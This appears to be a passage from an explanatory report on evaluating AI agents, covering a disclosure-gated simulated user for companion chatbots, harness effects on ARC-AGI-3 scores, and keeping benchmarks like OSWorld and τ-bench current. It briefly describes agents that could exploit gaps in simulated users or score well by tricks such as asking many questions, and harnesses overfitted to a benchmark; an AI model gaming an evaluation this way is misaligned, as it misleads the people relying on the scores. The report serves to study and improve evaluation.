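None of these experiments trained an agent against simulated users and then tested it with people. They show that a reality gap exists, but not how much an agent would learn to exploit it.

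### A simulated user that has to be won over

If a simulated user is too talkative, a chatbot can score well just by asking a lot of questions. One remedy is to make the simulated user withhold some information, as Liu, He and colleagues (2026) did in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* to test companion chatbots, which people talk to for emotional support.

Each simulated user has a list of things it might say, sorted into surface facts, feelings and deep vulnerabilities. A user might be sleeping badly, feel lonely, and be ashamed of how a marriage ended. How far it may open up depends on a level from 0 to 4:

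- It starts at 0, where it may mention only surface facts such as the bad sleep.
- If the chatbot accurately reflects how the user feels, the level rises to 2, and the user may talk about being lonely.
- If the chatbot keeps this up, the level rises to 3. If it then responds well to what the user has said about those feelings, the level rises to 4, which unlocks the shame. It can't skip a step.
- If the chatbot lectures the user or touches a sore point, the level falls by one and the user becomes guarded.
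- After a bland reply, the level falls to 1 if it was higher.

The last rule is odd because, at the top level, a bland reply lowers the level by three and a lecture lowers it by only one, although the lecture also puts the user on guard.

The team trained language models to behave this way and compared several designs. They ran the same 12 chatbots with each one and asked whether it kept both the ranking and the scores of an existing benchmark. The chosen design, with 122 billion parameters, had a rank correlation of 0.993 with the published ranking and caused no detectable change in any chatbot's score. The alternatives failed in different ways:

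| Rejected design | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Trained only on real conversations | It opened up almost as readily to bad chatbots as to good ones |
| Trained without being told what unlocks each item | Scores held, but the ranking shifted by up to three places |
| GPT-5.1 with written instructions and no training | The ranking barely changed, but every score rose by about 0.5 points |
| Smaller model with 35 billion parameters | Scores held, but the rank correlation fell to 0.853 |

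For the first row, the team compared how many simulated users got as far as talking about their feelings with a good chatbot and with a bad one. The difference was 61 percentage points after training on invented conversations and 8 points after training on real ones. Raters had judged the chatbot good in only 2.28% of the real conversations, so the model trained on them had seen few examples of someone being won over.

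The GPT-5.1 design also ranks the chatbots correctly but gives them wrong scores, an error that a team checking only the ranking would miss. If a team switched to this design halfway through a project, every chatbot's score would rise even if the chatbots hadn't changed.

However, the existing benchmark's user was an earlier simulator of the same kind, so agreement with that benchmark doesn't show agreement with people. Five raters from the project team saw a real person's next message beside the simulator's and mistook the simulator's for the real one 37.8% of the time. With a perfect imitation, the rate would be 50%. The raters judged the Chinese version, while the ranking test used only the English one, so neither version has passed both checks. Liu, He and colleagues also chose their two criteria after seeing some of the results.

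### One model, two scores

An agent's score also depends on its harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* defines this as the software around a model that controls its tools, memory and context. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to results thezvi quotes from ARC Prize, the benchmark's maker.

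ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. OpenAI had looked into the effect of the harness that summer, after its GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of a game grew past 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead, and the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

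OpenAI could study those games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a stronger test from September, on games that are not public. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, and 98.6% with the adapted one, which keeps its memory intact. At the low setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%, so the amount of reasoning made little difference with the adapted harness.

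The gap between 70.3% and 100% doesn't measure overfitting, because both harnesses presented the same benchmark and the games were no less familiar in the lower-scoring run. It is closer to the effect of testing a robot with one of its sensors unplugged. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and sells them with that ability, so the standard harness's result is something like a false alarm about how the product will perform.

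Developers can also overfit by building a harness around the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses that are made to solve the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer. OpenAI's two settings qualify because it already used them in its own products.

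A score of 100% also doesn't prove that there was no overfitting. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite endings, and a model could have become good at such games without becoming equally good at messier work. To find out, someone would have to keep the harness the same and change the games. ARC Prize now publishes labeled scores for both the standard harness and the adapted one. That is the right policy, because the standard harness is better for comparing companies under equal conditions and the adapted one is better for judging a product.

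### Keeping the tests in repair

Software tests go out of date faster than robot tests. OSWorld, which has agents carry out tasks on a desktop computer, originally included tasks on live websites. An agent that could do one of these tasks last month can fail it now because the site has moved a button, added a bot check or stopped selling the product named in the task. In July 2025, OSWorld's developers released OSWorld-Verified, which fixed faults that users had reported in the tasks and scoring. Scores from before and after these fixes aren't comparable, as with the numbered versions of the Ant task.

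A private copy of a website avoids this but, like any frozen simulator, gradually becomes outdated. Running a small set of tasks on live sites as well would show when the copy no longer matches the web that agents will use, as long as someone checks by hand whether each live task is still possible.

A simulated user may run on a model that another company owns and can retire, a problem that robotics doesn't have. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude Sonnet 3.5 in their study, but its maker had retired it in October 2025. A team can archive an old version of MuJoCo and run it years later, but it can't do that with a model it only rents, so a benchmark that depends on one may become impossible to repeat. The 122-billion-parameter simulated user for companion chatbots avoids this because its developers trained it and can keep a copy.

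Newer models may also have seen the benchmark's tasks in training. τ-bench came out in June 2024, and Seshadri and colleagues chose the May 2024 version of GPT-4o for both roles partly because it predates the benchmark. This keeps leaked tasks from skewing the comparison, but it means the study tested an agent that few people would still choose. To test a current model, developers need to write new tasks faster than the old ones spread across the web.
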